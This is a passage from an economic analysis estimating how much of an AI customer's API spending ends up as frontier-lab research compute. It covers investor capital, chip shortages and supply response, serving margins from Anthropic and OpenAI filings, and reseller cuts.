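The argument can apply even to customers whose payments are too small for investors to notice, because those payments can still have an effect on average. Suppose investors look only at revenue rounded to the nearest $100 million. A $10 million payment has a one in ten chance of raising the rounded figure by $100 million, so it raises that figure by $10 million on average.

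### Whether the extra capital is really extra

The weakest assumption in these models is that an extra dollar of revenue attracts as much capital as the average existing dollar does. Dickens's first two inputs are valuation divided by revenue and capital raised divided by valuation. When both come from the same company's averages, the valuation cancels out, leaving capital raised divided by revenue. Applying that ratio to every customer attributes the entire funding round to current revenue and none of it to the quality of the models, the reputation of the staff, or hopes for products that don't exist yet.

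Those hopes probably account for much of the price. PitchBook (2026), a firm that analyses private investments, calculated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation requires revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. That is roughly seven to nine times the $50 billion rate the company expected for this July. PitchBook also found that Anthropic's fair value would fall by 70 to 81 percent if its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service) dropped below 35 percent. A customer who is expensive to serve may therefore add little to the valuation.

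Dickens recognised that investors care more about growth than about revenue. He thought this made no difference in the short term, because an extra dollar of revenue in 2025 is also an extra dollar of growth over 2024. That is true in a customer's first year. If the customer spends the same amount the next year, that spending adds nothing to growth, and it gives an investor who pays for growth no reason to invest more.

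The models can also count the same capital twice. Dickens credited one year's subscription with a share of a whole funding round, but assumed elsewhere that a round lasts 18 months. Someone who subscribes for years would bring in $168 per round, or $112 a year, so crediting each year's payment with the full $168 overstates the effect by half.

Double counting can also occur when the API customer is a startup funded by investors. Suppose the startup raises $10 million and spends all of it on API access. A count of all AI investment already includes the $10 million, so adding the developer's revenue from the startup counts it again. If the same investors would otherwise have bought shares in Anthropic, the frontier developers receive no new money. They may have less for research, since part of an API payment covers the cost of serving the model.

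A developer that borrows against future revenue has to repay the loan from what customers pay later, so the loan brings research spending forward without adding to the total. Capital from selling shares doesn't have to be repaid. The developer can spend it in addition to the customer's cash, so it is legitimate to add the two.

The extra capital fits into the earlier formula as part of pass-through, p, which is research compute spending per dollar left after serving costs. Suppose a dollar of revenue leaves 60 cents after those costs and the developer puts half of that, 30 cents, into research compute. Then p is 0.5. If the dollar also brings in 70 cents from investors and half of that goes to research compute, the total rises to 65 cents and p becomes 65 divided by 60, or about 1.08. So p can exceed 1 even when a dollar of revenue adds less than a dollar of research compute spending. If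 the dollar instead brought in $2 of new capital, split the same way, research compute would get $1.30 and p would be about 2.2.

A developer that already has plenty of cash may not spend extra capital on research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. If it has already decided how much to spend, additional capital only adds to its balance, and money still unspent when developers reach a given level of capability hasn't helped them reach it sooner.

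A higher valuation doesn't have to mean more capital either. A company that needs $50 billion can sell 10 percent of itself at a valuation of $500 billion or 5 percent at $1 trillion. The only difference is that the existing owners keep a larger share at the higher valuation. Dickens instead assumes that a company raises a fixed percentage of its value, so a company whose value doubles will raise twice as much.

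Anthropic may still need more money than it has. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy compute at about $800 billion and expects it to need even more. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic offers new shares to the public. If it sells a fixed number of them, a higher share price brings in more cash. Whether that cash speeds up research depends on whether Anthropic would otherwise run short of money before it runs short of chips.

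## The view that chips are the limit, so more usage adds nothing or slows research

If developers run out of chips before they run out of money, a customer's payment may not help research. The customer's usage may even slow research, because answering requests also takes chip time. Christiano and Habryka disagreed about how much an extra dollar speeds up progress, but both assumed it could buy something useful.

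The argument has two parts, and the first is about prices. Suppose frontier developers rent all of the world's AI chips, and nobody can deliver more until next year. If the developers offer 10 percent more, the rent rises by 10 percent and they get the same chips. The chip response, c, is zero, so the extra research dollars, x, are also zero, however large the customer's bill.

The other part is that a developer whose chips are all busy can answer a new customer's requests only by taking chip time from something else, which may be an experiment. The formula for x leaves out this loss because it treats serving as a cash cost, as if the developer could always rent a few more chips for the new customer.

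### The shortage in 2026

A working AI chip needs a processor from an advanced factory, fast memory, packaging that joins the two, and a data centre with enough electricity. If any of these is in short supply, spending more on the others doesn't produce more computing power.

Memory was one of the components in short supply in 2026. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) cites an analyst's forecast that AI would take more than half of the world's production of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, in 2026 and 69 percent in 2027. The shortage had already made laptops and phones more expensive. Before ChatGPT, factories made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and the industry could meet early AI demand by switching that capacity to AI chips. Less capacity is left to switch as AI takes more of the world's production.

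Rental prices also rose. The H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022, had been getting cheaper to rent as it aged, but in 2026 its price began to rise sharply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the hourly price had risen about 30 percent by May, and names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause.

Developers also rationed customers' usage. Second Thoughts reports that Anthropic in particular tightened its usage limits and, while trying to free up chips, accidentally made its programming tool, Claude Code, worse at least three times. According to a press report quoted by Parekh in *AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a conference that growth had overwhelmed the company and increased its need for computing power.

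The world's AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months by Second Thoughts' count, but there was still a shortage because demand grew even faster. In such a market, extra money can still affect who gets the new chips.

OpenAI's first subscriptions are a better example of a time when chips mattered more than money. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told a reporter for Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026) that the company introduced them to keep the site usable in the months after launch. A paywall limited how much chip time people used. "We weren't even trying to make money," he said, and the revenue was a "really nice side effect". But he was describing a few months when unexpected demand exceeded what the company's chips could handle. OpenAI has since had years to spend subscription revenue on computing, and it now has about 50 million subscribers.

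### When serving takes chips from research

Developers have sometimes taken chips from research to serve customers. In March 2025, OpenAI released an image generator that became far more popular than the company had expected. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said the company had moved "a bunch of compute from research" to keep the product running, and called this "sacrificing the future for the present". Sam Altman, the chief executive, gave the same account in an interview covered by Okemwa in *OpenAI was forced to do a lot of unnatural things*. He added that OpenAI had slowed the release of new features and didn't have hundreds of thousands of chips sitting idle.

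In such a case, the projects with the weakest claim to compute probably lose it. In 2024, OpenAI set research compute in quarterly budget meetings, and researchers who needed more between meetings could request "flex" compute, according to Fortune (2024). Managers routinely turned down these requests from the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. A surge of customers might therefore hurt safety research more than it delays the next model.

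The problem lasts longer for Chinese developers, because American export controls keep them from buying the best chips at any price. Justin Lin, who leads Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January that "just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources", while OpenAI could devote a massive amount of compute to research (Business Today, 2026). For a company in that position, more usage may add nothing or slow research for years at a time.

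Anthropic protects its research more firmly. In an interview transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, explained how the company divides its chips. Anthropic reserves a minimum for model development, even if that makes customers harder to serve. Teams make their case for the rest, and the company can change the division at fairly short notice. Anthropic's staff also use its models heavily. Rao said the chips they use could bring in billions of dollars of revenue, but the company keeps them for staff because they speed up model development.

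Anthropic may also have a growing reason to keep the minimum high. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers faster, a developer should give them proportionally more compute, because they must run experiments to learn which of their ideas work.

If the minimum holds, a new customer's requests displace other customers' requests. Research then keeps its chip time but gets little extra money, because Anthropic loses about as much from the customers it turns away or slows down as it collects from the new one, unless it uses the shortage to raise prices. In the formula, the net-new share falls towards zero.

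Both kinds of displacement require demand the developer didn't foresee. Rao said Anthropic forecasts demand from the bottom up and buys compute for a range of outcomes over the next one to two years. A customer who fits the forecast uses chips that Anthropic rented to serve customers. The image generator's users took chips from research because OpenAI hadn't planned for their demand.

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a developer may be unable to move chips to research when a cloud company is using them to run the developer's model for customers. This arrangement accounted for roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Buying through a cloud company may therefore take no chips from research in the short run, although the developer might have been able to rent those chips later.

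Taken literally, the view implies that people who want slower AI progress should use the models as much as possible, preferably on free plans. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose slowing progress deliberately by having developers move chips from research to serving customers, with outside auditors checking the result. In their illustration, research on new capabilities falls from 66 to 20 percent of a company's compute, and serving customers takes 51 percent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the division of compute among three things the company wants the public to be able to track.

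But an agreement of this kind, unlike ordinary demand, limits what research can use. If a developer moves chips from research to paying customers this month, it can spend the revenue on more chips later.

### What $5 billion of short-term compute bought

Anthropic rented a large amount of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's amended share prospectus attributes the quarter's loss mainly to two items, one of which was $5.0 billion of this compute. You puts the company's whole compute bill for the quarter at nearly $10 billion, so about half of it went on chips that Anthropic had not secured years ahead.

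This is hard to reconcile with the claim that money can't buy chips. It does support the weaker claim that money buys less chip time at short notice, because the short-term compute cost "significantly more" than the same computing under multi-year contracts. If it cost twice as much, Anthropic got chip time worth $2.5 billion at the contract price and spent the other $2.5 billion on the premium, which is a chip response of 0.5. At a premium of 50 percent, the chip response would be 0.67.

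The prospectus doesn't state the exact premium, but two rough calculations give a range for it. Nolan reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19 to 15 percent between the second and third quarters, largely because of the expensive compute. Four percent of the quarter's $17 billion revenue is about $680 million. If the premium accounts for all of that, the chips bought with the $5 billion would have cost about $4.3 billion at contract prices, or 86 percent as much. Other things also affected the margin, including $600 million of price cuts and discounts, so this figure could be far off.

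The second calculation uses Anthropic's agreement in the spring to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by its competitor xAI, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. If the full sum paid for Colossus 1 alone, the price would be $5.70 per H100 per hour. Long contracts cost $1.30 to $1.60 in August 2025, according to survey figures in Epoch AI's documentation. At the $5.70 price, Anthropic would be getting about a quarter of the chip time that the same money would have bought in August 2025. The true share must be higher, since the deal also includes part of Colossus 2.

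Anthropic probably got chip time worth somewhere between 25 and 86 percent of what it paid. The gain for frontier developers as a group was smaller, because the chip time came from xAI, which is one of them. Second Thoughts describes xAI as unable to make use of Colossus 1, so its loss may not have mattered much, and the chips went to a company that was short of them. But Anthropic's bidding also raised the price that OpenAI and others paid for chips, a cost that doesn't appear in Anthropic's accounts.

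### Outbidding other users

The group's gain depends on how many chips it can get from other users. OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic together had only 15 to 20 percent. Epoch AI estimates that those two companies, xAI, and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably had less than half. The rest served smaller developers, companies running freely available models, and systems that recommend videos or choose advertisements.

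To turn these shares into a chip response, suppose that a 1 percent rise in the rental price gets frontier developers e percent more chip time. Their bill goes up by about 1 + e percent, of which 1 percent pays the higher price and e percent pays for chips. So

c = e / (1 + e)

Suppose the world has 100 units of chip time and can't add any. Frontier developers use 40 units and other users have 60. If the price rises by 1 percent and other users cut their use by half a percent, they free up 0.3 units. Frontier developers then get 0.75 percent more chip time, and their bill rises by 1.75 percent. The chip response is 0.75 divided by 1.75, or 0.43.

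The table repeats the calculation for other cases. Nobody has measured how readily other users give up chips, so the table's columns cover a range of guesses.

| Frontier developers' share of the world's chips | c if others cut use by 0.25% per 1% price rise | c if they cut use by 0.5% | c if they cut use by 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 40 percent | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
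| 80 percent | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

The middle row fits the five largest developers at the end of 2025. The left-hand column may be most realistic for some other users. Meta, for example, uses roughly half its AI chips for systems such as those that select posts and advertisements. These systems support a business worth more than $200 billion a year, so Meta won't readily give those chips up. A small company that runs a free model for its staff might stop running it much sooner.

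The calculation assumes that developers pay the new price on every chip, but multi-year contracts protect them from price increases on the chips they already have, which raises c. If only half of the bill in the example had risen with the market, c would have been 0.6 instead of 0.43. But these contracts give little protection to companies that grow this quickly. When a developer quadruples its chips in a year, three quarters of them are new.

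Market prices allow a rough check. Suppose a developer's yearly compute bill rises from $10 billion to $40 billion, about the rate at which Anthropic's has been growing, while chip time becomes 30 percent more expensive. The $40 billion then buys what $30.8 billion would have bought before, so 69 percent of the extra $30 billion bought more chip time and the rest went to higher prices. But chip time would probably have become cheaper without the surge in demand, since AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. Measured against that lower price, only 46 percent bought more chip time. Both figures assume that frontier developers caused the whole price rise, and that assumption is more likely to make them too low than too high.

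Frontier developers can't keep outbidding others forever. In a scenario from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's compute, grow their share by expanding a third faster than the world total, and hold about 80 percent within five years. Extra money would then go almost entirely into higher prices unless suppliers built more, as the bottom row of the table shows.

### New factories and power

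Suppliers do build more capacity over several years, and chip makers are building new factories. Forlini (2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*) reports that Anthropic intends to set up its own data centres. Nolan adds that the company expects these to replace its short-term compute with cheaper capacity.

Chip suppliers build factories for the demand they expect years from now. One application's spending is too small to show up in any forecast, but developers and suppliers forecast from total sales, so on average each customer raises their forecasts slightly. A customer who leaves after a year has less effect, because the factory its spending encouraged may not open until after the customer has left.

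To add new supply to the example, suppose that frontier developers have 80 percent of the world's chips and that others cut their use by half a percent when the price rises by 1 percent. If suppliers add 1 percent to the world's capacity in response to the same price rise, c rises from 0.11 to 0.58. If they add 5 percent, c is 0.86.

The industry's size is a reason to be cautious about the higher figure. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Epoch AI calculates that once frontier developers can no longer take chips from others, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if this spending more than doubled every year. It thinks that would require AI to speed up the whole economy dramatically. An extra dollar can still buy chips in a slower-growing industry, but each added factory will probably have to compete harder for memory, electricity and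 engineers.

### A delay followed by a gain

Suppose a customer's application unexpectedly makes $10 million worth of API calls in one quarter, and serving them takes $3 million worth of chip time. The developer has no spare chips and can't rent any that quarter, so it takes all of that chip time from research. If frontier research costs $50 billion a year, losing $3 million worth delays progress by about 32 minutes, by the formula x/R. Developers reach their end-of-quarter level of capability that much later than they would have without the customer's spending.

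The developer used chips it was already paying for, so its rental bill hasn't changed and it keeps the whole $10 million. A year later, it spends the money on research compute. At a chip response of 0.6, this gets it $6 million worth of chip time. Subtracting the $3 million that research lost leaves a net gain of $3 million. If research spending has doubled to $100 billion a year by then, that gain brings later levels of capability forward by about 16 minutes.

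| When developers reach the level | Net change in research chip time | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of the first quarter | $3 million less | 32 minutes later |
| Just after the developer has used the new chips | $3 million more | 16 minutes earlier |

The later gain makes up for the lost chip time only if the developer gets at least $3 million worth back. That requires a chip response of 0.3 if it spends all the money on research compute, or 0.6 if it spends only half. Below the threshold that applies, the customer slows research permanently. A customer who costs less to serve is more likely to produce a gain, because both thresholds would halve if serving took 15 percent of the bill instead of 30 percent.

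An application that keeps growing faster than the developer expects will cause a new delay each quarter. Once its growth becomes predictable, the developer can rent chips for it in advance, and the delays stop.

### The chip response at each horizon

Over a few weeks, c is close to zero. Rao said in the interview that Anthropic can't order a gigawatt of computing power and receive it a week later. Epoch AI assumes in its documentation that new chips typically take six weeks to six months to go from sale to operation. A developer can still rent a few existing chips from cloud companies at short notice, so 0.2 is a reasonable upper limit for c. Research may also lose chips, which can make the total effect negative.

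Over periods of a few months to two years, developers mostly compete for chips that exist or that suppliers have already planned. With a 40 percent share of the world's chips and no new supply, the calculation gave 0.27 to 0.60, and the check against market prices gave 0.46 to 0.69. Suppliers can also speed up some deliveries in that time, which supports a range of 0.3 to 0.7.

Beyond two years, the answer depends mainly on how readily suppliers expand. The examples with new factories gave 0.58 and 0.86. A range of 0.6 to 0.9 allows for some lasting rise in costs.

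| Time after the payment | What developers can do with extra money | Chip response | Chip time taken from research |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few weeks | Rent the few chips still available | 0 to 0.2 | Up to the full amount needed to serve unexpected requests |
| A few months to two years | Outbid other users and pay for faster delivery | 0.3 to 0.7 | Little, once forecasts catch up with demand |
| More than two years | Pay for new factories, data centres and power | 0.6 to 0.9 | Close to none |

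## How much of an API payment is left after serving the customer

The chip response applies only to the money a developer has left after serving the customer, so the next factor to estimate is the margin after serving, m. The costs of serving are chip time, any reseller's cut, and small amounts for support and payment processing. They exclude research, advertising and most salaries, because those cost about the same whether or not one more customer signs up.

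### The cost of chip time

The best evidence on Anthropic comes from its filing for a stock-market listing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives revenue of $16.286 billion for the first half of 2026. Downing reported an estimate that less than a third of the compute bill went to serving customers. A third of the bill is $2.98 billion, or about 18 cents for each dollar of revenue, so at least 82 cents was left:

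1 − (8.945 / 3) / 16.286 = 0.82

Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* uses a margin of 85 percent, which is also SemiAnalysis's estimate. At that margin, serving customers cost $2.4 billion, or 27 percent of the compute bill, which is consistent with "less than a third". These figures all start from the same filing, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

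Splitting the bill also takes some judgement about how much of a chip's rent counts as serving, because the same chip may be used to serve customers during the day and run experiments at night, or be kept in reserve for busy hours. The margin isn't very sensitive to that judgement. It was 73 cents of each dollar if serving took half the bill, and 45 cents if it took the whole bill.

The 82 percent margin accounts for only the cost of chip time, not support staff, payment fees or the cloud companies' cuts. Anthropic books those cuts as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

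Even so, it is about twice the margin reported for 2025. According to *Can AI companies become profitable?*, a study for Epoch AI by Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), Anthropic projected a gross margin of around 40 percent in December 2025. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, puts its 2025 revenue at $4.585 billion, so a 40 percent margin implies costs of about $2.8 billion. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic apparently spent no more than $3 billion on serving while bringing in three and a half times as much revenue.

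Part of the improvement may be real, because newer models may need less chip time per dollar of sales and Anthropic may keep its chips busier. But the figures may also cover different costs. If the 40 percent was calculated after subtracting reseller cuts or the cost of serving free users, it would be lower than a margin that subtracts only the cost of paying customers' chip time.

Outsiders can easily overstate serving costs. Before the filing, PitchBook used data on Anthropic's compute to estimate a gross margin of about 44 percent for the second quarter. With the revenue Anthropic later reported, that margin would mean costs of $6.5 billion, which is more than the roughly $5.6 billion the company spent on all its compute that quarter, including research.

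The fall in costs also helps explain why SemiAnalysis found a margin of nearly 90 percent on added revenue. At its first-half rate, Anthropic was earning $28 billion a year more than in 2025 and spending at most $3.2 billion a year more on serving, or at most 11 or 12 cents per added dollar of revenue. But this comparison counts savings on existing customers as if they reduced the cost of serving new ones. A new customer's requests need about as much chip time as anyone else's, so 18 cents per dollar is a safer estimate of the cost of serving them.

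### Why 1.72 is not a margin

In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was 1.72 times its compute and infrastructure expense, down from 2.08 times in the second. That expense includes research compute, so the 42 percent of revenue left after it is not a gross margin, although it is similar to the gross margin for 2025. Using 42 percent for m would subtract research compute from the customer's payment before calculating how much of the payment goes to research compute.

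Suppose a developer earns $100 and spends $20 on serving and $30 on research compute. Its revenue is twice its compute bill. If it doubles its research compute to $60, that ratio falls to 1.25, but m is still 0.8 because serving still costs $20. A falling ratio can therefore mean that more money is going to research, whereas a falling margin would suggest that less is.

Sacra likewise warns that the ratio doesn't establish a gross margin. Anthropic attributed the decline mainly to the $5 billion of expensive short-term compute it rented that quarter. If serving still took a third of the total bill, it cost 19 cents per dollar of revenue, only slightly more than before. If all the short-term compute was used to serve customers, that compute alone cost 29 cents per dollar, and the margin was at most 71 percent. The first-half figure may therefore be too high for a period when chips are scarce.

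### The reseller's cut

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029* cites a report that Amazon has received roughly half of Anthropic's gross profit on sales through Amazon, which is what remains after Anthropic pays Amazon to run the model. If running the model costs 18 cents per dollar of sales, 82 cents is left and each company gets about 41.

Amazon's cut is half of the profit, so it grows as serving gets cheaper. When serving cost 60 cents of each dollar a customer paid, Amazon and Anthropic each got 20 cents. Cheaper serving has since raised that to 41 cents each.

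Accounting conventions can hide the cloud company's cut or make it hard to compare between companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) describes how the two companies differ. When a customer pays $100 through a cloud company, Anthropic records all $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense, which is called gross reporting. On certain sales through partners such as Microsoft, OpenAI records only the part it keeps, which is called net reporting. The choice depends largely on which company controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions about which method to use.

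Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $20 of it, and the chip time costs $30. The developer has $50 left, so m is 0.5. If the developer reports gross revenue and counts the cloud company's cut as a marketing expense, its margin after chip costs will be 70 percent. If it reports net revenue, its revenue is $80 and its margin is 62.5 percent. Both margins are too high to use in a calculation that starts from the customer's bill.

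The correction is modest for Anthropic as a whole. A source familiar with its finances told Axios that net reporting would lower its revenue by 6 to 10 percent. PYMNTS similarly puts payouts at roughly a tenth of projected revenue. Subtracting 6 to 10 cents from 82 cents leaves 72 to 76 cents.

That average covers both direct sales, on which no reseller takes a cut, and sales through resellers that take a large one. If every cloud company had Amazon's terms, an average cut of 6 to 10 percent would mean that 15 to 24 percent of Anthropic's sales went through resellers. But their terms may well differ, and companies can renegotiate them. Parekh quotes a projection that Anthropic would pay cloud providers $1.9 billion in 2026. Anthropic's sales have grown so fast, though, that 6 to 10 percent of its revenue in the first nine months already came to $2.0 billion to $3.3 billion.

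The table follows one dollar through Anthropic's accounts. It deducts 8 cents for the average reseller's cut and an assumed 3 cents for support and payment processing. Card fees alone can take about 3 cents of each dollar a small customer pays. A large customer who pays by bank transfer costs less to bill but may need more help from staff.

| One dollar paid for Anthropic's models | Bought directly | Bought through Amazon | Average over all sales |
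|---|---|---|---|
| Chip time | 18 cents | 18 cents | 18 cents |
| Reseller's cut | None | 41 cents | 8 cents |
| Support and payment | 3 cents | 3 cents | 3 cents |
| Left for Anthropic | 79 cents | 38 cents | 71 cents |

When an application switches from buying directly from Anthropic to buying through Amazon, Anthropic therefore has half as much left, even if the application's bill stays the same. If the application buys through Google instead, the cut goes to Google, which is also a frontier developer and may spend some of it on its own research.

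### OpenAI's margin in the GPT-5 period and since

Sevilla and colleagues estimated what OpenAI earned from running its models while GPT-5 was its main one, from August 7 to December 11, 2025. They couldn't separate the costs of a single model, so they treated everything OpenAI sold in those four months, including ChatGPT and the API, as one bundle. They knew OpenAI's approximate revenue in July and at the end of the year, and by assuming steady growth in between, they estimated revenue of $6 billion for the period.

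They then estimated four kinds of cost. Serving cost about $4 billion, a figure they got by dividing a reported full-year cost in proportion to revenue. Staff cost about $1 billion, assuming 40 percent of pay went to running products and the rest to research. Marketing cost $0.5 billion, and legal, office and administrative costs came to $0.2 billion.

OpenAI had about 30 percent of its revenue left after serving costs alone (90 percent confidence interval: 25 to 45 percent). After all four costs, its margin was about −5 percent (−30 to 10 percent). Neither figure deducts the share of revenue that OpenAI owed Microsoft, reportedly about 20 percent.

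The 30 percent figure is closer to m, because one more API customer hardly changes OpenAI's spending on staff, marketing or offices. But the figure includes the cost of answering people who use ChatGPT for free, which an API customer doesn't increase either. According to press figures the study cites, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on serving paying users in 2025, out of a total of more than $8 billion. Revenue was $13.1 billion, so serving paying users cost 34 cents per dollar of revenue and left 66 cents. If Microsoft took 20 cents of each dollar, OpenAI kept 46 cents.

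OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public later. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports revenue of $13.07 billion and a cost of revenue of $7.5 billion, which gives a gross margin of 43 percent, up from 28 percent in 2024. The cost of revenue is lower than the $8.8 billion that Sevilla and colleagues had inferred for serving alone, so OpenAI may have booked some of the cost of free users elsewhere, possibly under sales and marketing. That expense rose from $1.1 billion to $5.7 billion in a year, and Sevilla and colleagues already suspected that earlier reports of marketing costs included free users' chip time.

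OpenAI had revenue of $5.7 billion and a cost of revenue of $3.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026), a Chinese-language article that relays figures from The Information. Its gross margin was therefore 39 percent, up from 33 percent a year earlier.

The value of m depends on what the $3.5 billion includes. Sevilla and colleagues point out that accounting rules would normally include Microsoft's share in it. If that share is 20 percent and the rest is all chip time for paying users, m is 0.39. If free users instead account for 40 to 50 percent of the chip time, as the study estimated for 2025, serving paying users costs $1.2 billion to $1.4 billion and m is 0.55 to 0.59. A range of 0.4 to 0.6 is therefore reasonable for OpenAI, before subtracting a few cents per dollar for support and payments. API customers may also be cheaper or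 more expensive to serve than ChatGPT subscribers, and the company-wide figures can't show which.

### Why one customer's margin differs from the average

Customers can pay very different prices for the same amount of computation. The table starts from a customer who buys directly at list price and costs 18 cents to serve for each dollar they pay. This is a simplification, because the 18 cents is an average that already includes discounted sales. The discounts are illustrative, and the margins leave out support and payment costs.

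| Type of use | Customer pays, per dollar at list price | Chip time costs | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price | $1.00 | 18 cents | 82 percent |
| Negotiated discount of 20 percent | 80 cents | 18 cents | 78 percent |
| Most of the input already in the cache | 61 cents | 15 cents | 75 percent |
| Batch job at half price, same chip cost | 50 cents | 18 cents | 64 percent |
| Batch job at half price, half the chip cost | 50 cents | 9 cents | 82 percent |
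| $200 monthly plan, used for work worth $2,000 at API prices | 10 cents | 18 cents | −80 percent |

The caching row uses the 8-cent request from the first section, whose price falls to 4.9 cents when most of its input is in the cache. The chip time saved by caching depends on how much of the work is reading the input rather than writing the answer. In this row, reading is assumed to take a fifth of the chip time, so caching lowers the price by a larger percentage than it lowers the cost. If reading takes half, price and cost fall by about the same percentage, and the margin stays at 82 percent.

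Batch jobs don't need an immediate answer, so the developer can run them when chips would otherwise be idle. The extra chip cost could then be close to zero, and even a heavily discounted job would have a high margin. If a shortage forces the developer to rent chips at twice the usual price to answer urgent requests, the cost rises from 18 cents to 36 and the margin falls to 64 percent.

The margin also depends on the model. According to Sacra, customers pay five times as much per token for Fable 5.1 as for the smaller Sonnet 5.5. Fable has the higher margin only if it uses less than five times as much chip time per token.

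The amount left after serving the customer varies most with flat-rate plans. At 18 cents of chip time per dollar of API-priced work, a $200 monthly plan covers the cost of serving the subscriber until they use about $1,100 worth in a month. Beyond that, each request adds to the developer's loss. A software company may pay by the token for its product while its programmers use subscriptions, so it needs to estimate the two separately.

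Anthropic's subscriptions bring in more than they cost to serve overall, even with heavy users. Subscriptions provided 21 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and usage-based sales provided the rest. If the share was the same in the first half, subscribers paid $3.4 billion in those six months, more than the estimated cost of serving all of Anthropic's customers.

Some applications also send part of their traffic to models that no frontier developer runs. The programming tool Cursor offers Composer 2.5, a model it built on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download it and run it on rented chips. Cursor pays no frontier developer when it answers a request with Composer.

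For such a company, the calculation should start from its API bill, not its whole AI budget. If it spends $10 million a year on AI but $6 million of that goes to running its own model, only $4 million counts. The margin on that $4 million may be lower than usual. A company that handles routine requests with its own model may send the frontier model mostly long, difficult tasks, which can take more chip time per token. It can also negotiate a discount more easily because it can move traffic elsewhere.

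m also changes when customers switch between frontier developers. Sacra cites a report that Spellbook, which makes contract review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. If Anthropic keeps 79 cents of each dollar from such a customer and OpenAI keeps 50, moving $1 million of spending to OpenAI leaves the two developers with $290,000 less in total, even though the customer spends the same amount.

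### A range for the margin

For an ordinary API customer, a reasonable central estimate is that 65 cents of each dollar is left after the cost of serving them. This is between the 71 cents that Anthropic keeps on average and the 40 to 60 cents that OpenAI probably keeps. The estimate gives more weight to Anthropic's figure because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, while OpenAI's API costs are harder to separate from those of its large consumer business.

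The high value is 0.85, for a customer who buys directly and is cheap to serve. It relies on SemiAnalysis's figure of nearly 90 percent for the margin on added revenue, less a few cents per dollar for support and payment processing. The low value is 0.4, which fits a purchase of Anthropic's models through Amazon or the less favourable reading of OpenAI's accounts. The value could be lower still for a customer who combines Amazon's terms with a large discount. A $10 million API bill leaves the developer with $6.5 million in the central case, $8.5 million in the high case and $4 million in the low case.

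## Whether leftover revenue becomes research compute

After paying to serve customers, Anthropic spends about half of its remaining revenue on research compute. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that serving customers cost the company $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, which left $13.9 billion of revenue. The rest of its compute bill, about $6.5 billion, went to research. That is an average of 47 cents per leftover dollar, or 54 cents after also deducting resellers' cuts and support costs. Kahn puts research computing at $9.7 billion, but that is more than Anthropic's whole compute bill, so it probably includes researchers' pay.

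Pass-through, p, concerns the next dollar of revenue, not the average dollar. Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at three developers in 2025 shows how misleading the average can be.

| Developer and period | Revenue | Cost of serving | Research compute | Research compute per dollar left after serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $2.7 billion | $4.1 billion | $2.28 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $53 million | $38 million | $142 million | $9.47 |
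| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $27 million | $9 million | $183 million | $10.17 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $2.4 billion | $6.5 billion | $0.47 |

Z.ai's investors were paying for its research and would have done so even if revenue had been a little higher or lower, so an extra dollar from customers surely didn't lead Z.ai to spend another $10 on research.

Changes over time come closer to showing how much of each added dollar goes to research compute. Between 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, the money Anthropic had left after serving customers and paying resellers rose by about $46 billion a year. Its spending on research compute rose by about $23 billion a year, or 50 cents per added dollar. But some of that spending growth would have happened without the added revenue. Better models attracted customers and investors at the same time, and Tadepalli argues that AI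 tools gave Anthropic a separate reason to buy more research compute.

### Total research spending

The formula x/R also needs a value for R, annual research spending. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have 2026 figures from which to estimate R in dollars.

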